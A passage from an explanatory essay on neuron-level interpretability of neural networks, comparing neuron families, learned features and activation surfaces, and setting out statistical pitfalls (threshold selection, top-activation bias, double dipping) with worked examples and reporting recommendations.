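An advantage of a family over a surface is that researchers can name and ablate its units. For example, removing the period-2 pair of addition neurons produced the parity errors expected from its period. A surface has no members to remove, so researchers first have to find the directions it occupies.

A list of families is shorter than a list of single neurons. Arora and colleagues say that even their sparse circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them. Their six groups for the Dallas question are based on meaning and role, so they are closer to neuron communities than to families. Nobody has shown that the members of the "Texas" group share a response shape.

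Grouping neurons into families misses anything spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. No formula with a peak and a preferred value describes such a set. Even within vision, the neuron that responds to curves at two orientations is hard to classify, since it belongs in the family twice.

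Both problems get smaller if a family can include directions as well as neurons. Gorton's curve features share a shape and differ in preferred angle, so they meet the definition as well as the neurons do, with fewer gaps. But these members come from an SAE, so they are subject to its errors and depend on its dictionary size. Families and learned features are therefore less opposed than they first appear, since a family is defined by how its units relate to each other, and those units can be neurons, features, or the pieces into which a dictionary has cut a surface.

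### Which description predicts most for its length?

A fair comparison would ask how well each description predicts activations and interventions that nobody used in writing it, and charge each one for its length. Take ten curve detectors measured at 36 angles, and suppose that a dictionary finds 20 curve features among them:

| Description | What it has to list | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 36 activations for each of ten neurons | 360 |
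| Family | One shape at 36 angles, plus an angle, gain and baseline for each member | 66 |
| Learned features | 20 directions with ten entries each, before saying when each is active | 200 |
| Surface, with two waves | A constant and two waves for each of ten axes | 50 |
| Surface, with four waves | A constant and four waves for each of ten axes | 90 |

The surface is the shortest description if the tuning curves are broad enough for two waves to describe them. Narrower curves need more waves, and then the family is shorter. The score also depends on accuracy, which is usually included by adding to each description's length the length of the corrections it needs to reproduce the new data. A family whose members differ in many small ways needs many corrections, and with enough data its total length could exceed that of ten separate tuning curves.

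Each description should also have to predict the effects of every kind of intervention, because each does well on interventions defined in its own terms. For example, a description based on a surface should predict what happens when a researcher ablates the neuron that peaks at 50°, and one based on neurons should predict what happens when a researcher moves the activations 10° around the ring. Arora and colleagues compared two of the four candidates on one kind of intervention, and they counted units without counting the information needed to describe each one. A neuron and an SAE feature therefore counted equally, although the feature also requires learning and storing a direction of 4,096 numbers.

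The tests that Tigges and colleagues used for single neurons could be adapted to families fairly easily. A researcher could give the judging model one description of a family, with each member's preferred value, and check whether it predicts the members' activations as well as it does from separately written descriptions with the same total number of words. The family description should give clearly better predictions for the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but it would be surprising if it did so for the neurons that put "John" into a sentence.

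## What goes wrong when only the most salient members are described?

One description of a family can replace separate descriptions of its neurons only if it also fits the neurons nobody has examined. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of research on language models, notes that the methods it reviews cover only the top-ranked neurons. Conclusions drawn from such neurons can go wrong in four ways, each with a different remedy.

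### Extending a description from a few members to all of them

Suppose a family has twenty members, and a researcher estimates how much each one adds to a model's score for the correct answer. Three members contribute 5, 4 and 3 units, and the other seventeen contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 29. The researcher studies the top three, finds that they respond to the same kind of input, and writes that "the family" responds to it. But those three contribute only 12 of the 29 units, or 41%, and the researcher has not looked at the seventeen neurons that contribute the rest.

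The seventeen might have the same response shape with a lower gain, in which case the sentence is true but unsupported. They might also be a mixed collection that met the selection rule for unrelated reasons. The contributions alone can't tell us which. (Adding them up also assumes that the members act independently, which is wrong if some can replace others, as in the "an" group.)

The less striking neurons can carry the same information as the striking ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read details of a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. An accurate account of the selective neurons alone would have missed that the other neurons also carried this information.

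The remedy is to examine some members at random. If a proportion p of a large family doesn't fit the description, the probability that 30 random members all fit is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 30 randomly chosen members all fit, then at most about 9.5% of the family does not fit, at 95% confidence. If one of the 30 fails, the limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 members without a failure. Small families need fewer checks because the same sample covers more of the family. If 30 random members of a family of 40 all fit, at most two of the remaining ten do not, at the same confidence.

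This calculation doesn't apply to the 30 highest-ranked members, even if all of them fit. It also counts members rather than measuring their effects, so in the family of twenty it would make sense to examine all three strong members and a random sample of the other seventeen, and report the two results separately. The researcher should also set the criterion for fitting before looking, such as a shifted correlation of at least 0.9 with the family's average curve.

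### Letting a threshold decide membership

A random sample represents only the neurons on the list it came from, and that list usually depends on a threshold. Feucht and colleagues left only the 28 addition neurons active in layer 18 and found that most of the errors occurred when both numbers were large. They had selected these neurons using a cutoff of 0.4 on a score for how much of a neuron's output lies in the answer subspace, and they suspect that this cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

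Their results on other tasks only partly support this explanation. Keeping only the 28 neurons raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on questions that added 13 to 24 months, but lowered it by about 18 points on questions that added 24 to 48 hours. We would expect this pattern if long-period neurons were missing, because the month totals go no higher than 36 while the hour totals reach about 72. But accuracy also fell by 10 points on questions that added 8 to 14 weekdays, where the totals are at most 21. There are few such questions, so the drop may be partly noise. If it is real, something other than long periods is missing too.

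A cutoff on this score can exclude neurons with large effects, because the score ignores how active a neuron is. Suppose neuron A's output weights have a length of 3 inside the answer subspace and 4 outside it. Its score is 3/5 = 0.6, so it passes. Neuron B has 3 inside and 8 outside, so its score is 3/8.54 = 0.35 and it fails. If A's activation is 1 and B's is 2, A adds 3 units to the subspace and B adds 6, so the cutoff excludes the neuron that contributes more.

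Selecting neurons by a different rule gives a different list. The attribution ranking that Shilov and colleagues used recovered between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found, depending on the task. The share was lowest for addition, where 23 of the 40 most influential neurons were not among the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had found. Some of those 23 may do something other than add, but we can't tell that from the threshold.

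A short list of neurons can predict a behaviour very well without being the only list that does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes this point about neurons that supposedly indicate when a language model is making something up. Researchers usually find them by training a classifier on the activations with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. Suppose two neurons have identical activations on every input. The classifier can give the first a weight of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. All three choices make the same predictions and have the same penalty, so a neuron may be missing from the list only because a near-duplicate took its place.

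The paper recommends checking for such correlations by default and comparing the lists of neurons found with different datasets or models, instead of only checking whether the classifier still works. When the information is spread over many neurons, a classifier can work on a second dataset even if a search of that dataset would select different neurons.

The equivalent check for a family is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds and with at least one other selection rule, then report which conclusions change. In layer 18, plotting the tuning curves of neurons that score between 0.3 and 0.4 would be a quick way to look for missing long periods.

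### Describing each member by its strongest activations

Someone who examines every member of a family can still describe each one badly by looking only at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and looked at the sentences that activated it most in different collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

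To see how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they found, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
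| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. The result for random directions is a particular problem for anyone who relies on top examples, because nobody had a reason to think those directions meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. They also cite the narrowness of each source and the annotators' readiness to see patterns.

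Top examples can also make two neurons look related. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. A program that groups neurons by their top examples could put some of these 56 together because of a few unusual sentences, even if their responses to ordinary sentences had little in common.

(The neurons in this study were the numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence. The case for superposition is stronger there than inside a layer, so the rate of illusions may be lower for neurons such as those that do addition.)

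In the same study, Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a better method, dividing each neuron's activations into five bands and counting how often common tokens appeared in each. For between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neuron and token, depending on the source, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Chance would produce this in 1.7% of pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Some neurons therefore do have a consistent relationship to particular words, but finding it required examining the whole range of activations in several sources.

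### Testing explanations that GPT-4 wrote

Automatic descriptions have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from the 0.6% that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each explanation, a language model wrote sentences containing words that should activate the neuron according to the explanation. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

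When an explanation predicted that a neuron would be active, it was active 64% of the time (precision). The explanations covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday in one sentence, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is fairly strict because it counts any activation above zero. The explanations seem to describe some of what activates each neuron, but they leave out other things that activate it and include some that don't.

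Such explanations could have scored so well because the original score used only ten pieces of text, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the five random pieces contains "2001". If one piece in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

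Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons as described. In one task, the model names the capital of a country. If neurons labeled "locations" encode the country, copying their activations from a prompt about another country should change the answer. On most tasks, copying the activations of neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as copying those of random neurons. Neurons chosen by comparing their activations on relevant and irrelevant words did much better.

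Their results for groups matter most here. They trained a simple formula to predict from several neurons at once whether a word matched an explanation, and measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

| Number of neurons | Neurons with similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sixteen neurons with matching labels predict the concept well, but only slightly better than sixteen random neurons. A group's good fit therefore means little without a comparison to random groups of the same size.

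### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50. They ablated each neuron in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the changes, ignoring whether each was an improvement:

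| Images, from the top of the ranking | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% |

One popular method of describing neurons used only the top 15 images, which can miss a neuron's weaker responses. For example, one neuron in the last group of layers activates most strongly for snow and skiing, but less strongly for dog-like animals. The table may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because zeroing a neuron also removes any constant signal it sends on every image. But even if removing that signal caused half the effect, the top 15 images would account for well under 1% of the rest.

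Later methods still rely mostly on the strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that stores each feature's 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates several explanations for each neuron instead of one and improves them using new text. It finds an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two other models. This helps with polysemantic neurons, but the meanings all come from text that activates the neuron strongly, so a neuron with a separate role at low activations would still look simpler than it is.

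*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a neuron's weights to improve its description, then tests the description on inputs below the strongest activations as well. Its largest advantage over a strong method that relies on top activations was on inputs ranked 100 to 500, where its descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons. A second method, which combines top activations with a simpler reading of the weights, nearly tied with it on the top 100 inputs but did worse further down the ranking. A test on the top 100 alone would have missed most of the difference. But ranks 100 to 500 are still near the top of a large collection of text, so this doesn't test the whole range.

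Another approach attaches a description to part of a neuron's activation range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), the range for a concept extends a chosen number of standard deviations, τ, either side of the neuron's average activation on that concept. Suppose a neuron averages 4 for snow and 2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With τ = 1, the range is 3.5 to 4.5 for snow and 1.5 to 2.5 for dogs, so a researcher can alter one without affecting the other. With τ = 2.5, the ranges overlap between 2.75 and 3.25. The approach works well for a neuron whose concepts produce different levels of activation, but not for one that responds equally to cats and cars.

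The remedy for a family is to take inputs from every part of each member's response range, and from more than one source. A tuning curve already covers weak and strong responses along the family's variable, but experimenters also need to test ordinary inputs. A curve detector that also responds weakly to fur will have a normal tuning curve if it is tested only on drawings of curves.

### Choosing and judging members on the same data

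Suppose the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B responded at random to 20 stimuli. About 14 of them would have a correlation of 0.65 or more with any given tuning curve. If a researcher selected those neurons and measured their fit on the same 20 stimuli, the average correlation would be above 0.65, but on 20 new stimuli it would be close to zero. The scores of neurons that really belong to a family would usually drop too, though by less, because selecting for high scores favours neurons that scored higher by chance.

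Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the problem, traces concern about it to the 1940s and quotes a statistician who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal". The practice remains common in fields including neuroscience and genomics.

The simplest remedy is to split the data. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a search for neurons linked to truthful answers, uses half the examples to select neurons and the other half to test them. Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of their images for writing a description, 10% for tuning the method and 20% for the final test. They also use different models to write the descriptions and to judge them, because a single model could make the same error about a concept in both steps and give a wrong description a high score. When there is too little data to split, selective inference can sometimes adjust the statistics for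 the selection.

New examples from the same source can share its peculiarities, as with photographs of curves. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split the Quora questions at random, the second half would probably have confirmed that their first neuron responds to questions about songs.

The addition neurons provide another example. Feucht and colleagues repeated their tests with new wordings, including two for hours:

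| Wording | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Learning 24-hour time in the military | 86% | 79% | 48% |
| The time of a flight | 39% | 20% | 23% |

On the flight question, the model did slightly worse with only the 28 neurons than with only the rest of the layer. Removing the 28 lowers accuracy considerably, so they matter for that wording, but they are nowhere near enough on their own. Testing more prompts with the original wording would not have revealed this.

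### When salient examples are a good guide

It is still reasonable to start with salient examples. The best-studied curve detector is usually inactive, so a random set of 30 image patches would contain only about three that activate it, most of them weakly. Looking at the strongest examples is a much quicker way to find hypotheses to test. These examples also have more effect individually. In ResNet-50, the top 15 images are 0.03% of the total but account for 0.26% of a neuron's effect, so their effect per image is almost nine times the average.

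A few members can also produce most of an effect. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues found that the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect on their tasks. That 20% still included hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. If the three strong members in the family of twenty had contributed 50, 40 and 30 units instead of 5, 4 and 3, they would have made up 88% of the total. A description of those three would then explain most of what the family does, though it might not be true of the other seventeen.

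Salient examples are therefore a sound basis for a hypothesis, as long as other evidence is used to test it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) automates both steps for image models, proposing a concept for a neuron and then checking it against the neuron's activations. Its descriptions matched those activations better than the descriptions from earlier methods did. Such a check should test examples of the proposed concept and also search for other inputs that activate the neuron. Testing examples of the concept alone can reveal that the neuron doesn't respond to Thursday, but not that it responds to Philadelphia.

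### What a report on a family should include

Five pieces of information would let a reader judge most claims about a family. The addition study supplies nearly all of them:

| What to report | In the addition study |
|---|---|
| The membership rule | At least 0.4 of the output weights' length in the answer subspace, a cutoff chosen by eye |
| Members examined, out of the total | All 28 |
| A random sample of members | Unnecessary, because the plots cover all 28 |
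| Removal and keep-only tests on fresh data | Both tests on four tasks and six new wordings |
| The unexplained remainder | 8 points of accuracy on addition, mostly with large numbers, and larger gaps on some new wordings |

The study's main gap is that it reports the accuracy of its membership rule at only one cutoff. The random sample matters much more for a large family. If 2,000 neurons meet a rule, a researcher could examine the 20 strongest to form a description, test it on 30 others chosen at random, and report that 29 of the 30 fit. The reader would know that up to about 15% of the rest may not fit. This takes less work than many studies already put into their most striking neurons.

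The two ablation tests should be used together because they fail in different ways. Removing a group may do little damage if other neurons can do the same job, which hides the group's importance. Keeping only the group can do a lot of damage even if every member fits the description, because the rule missed some members. The remainder is worth reporting even when nobody can explain it. Feucht and colleagues' only clue that some neurons might be missing was that the errors were concentrated among large numbers.

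### Claims about examples, families and models

Hu and colleagues propose principles for deciding what researchers can conclude from a finding inside a network. The first is that every conclusion depends partly on how the researcher made the measurement. The others separate questions that a single impressive result can seem to answer at once: whether the chosen unit is the right one, whether the network uses the information it represents, what a component does with that information, how the components depend on each other, and what stays the same under other conditions.

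Under these principles, different claims need different evidence. A recording is enough to support the claim that one of the addition neurons responds to seven hours after 06:00, because that claim is about a single example. The claim that the 28 neurons respond periodically is about a family, so it needs a membership rule and either a complete survey or a random sample. To show that the model uses these neurons, researchers have to intervene on them.

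Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the neurons do. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches stopped them from singing normally, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden loss seems to disrupt other regions that could work without the silenced one. Ablating a neuron could mislead researchers in the same way, by disrupting later layers that normally receive its signal. Such disruption explains the parity errors after removal of the period-2 pair less easily than it would explain a general drop in accuracy.

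A claim about language models in general needs evidence from several of them. A family may recur across models more consistently than its individual members do. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. A second model could therefore add in the same way with 50 neurons in a different layer, and a search for exact copies of the original 28 would miss them.

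Suppose an article contains this sentence:

"Language models add numbers using a family of 28 neurons."

The evidence supports something narrower:

We selected 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B by their output weights. When the model adds two numbers, all 28 respond periodically to the total. With only these neurons active in that layer, accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 falls from 95% to 86%, and most errors involve large numbers.

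The second version gives the model, the layer, the selection rule and how much the 28 neurons leave unexplained. It drops the word "family" because the 28 neurons form six groups instead of one.
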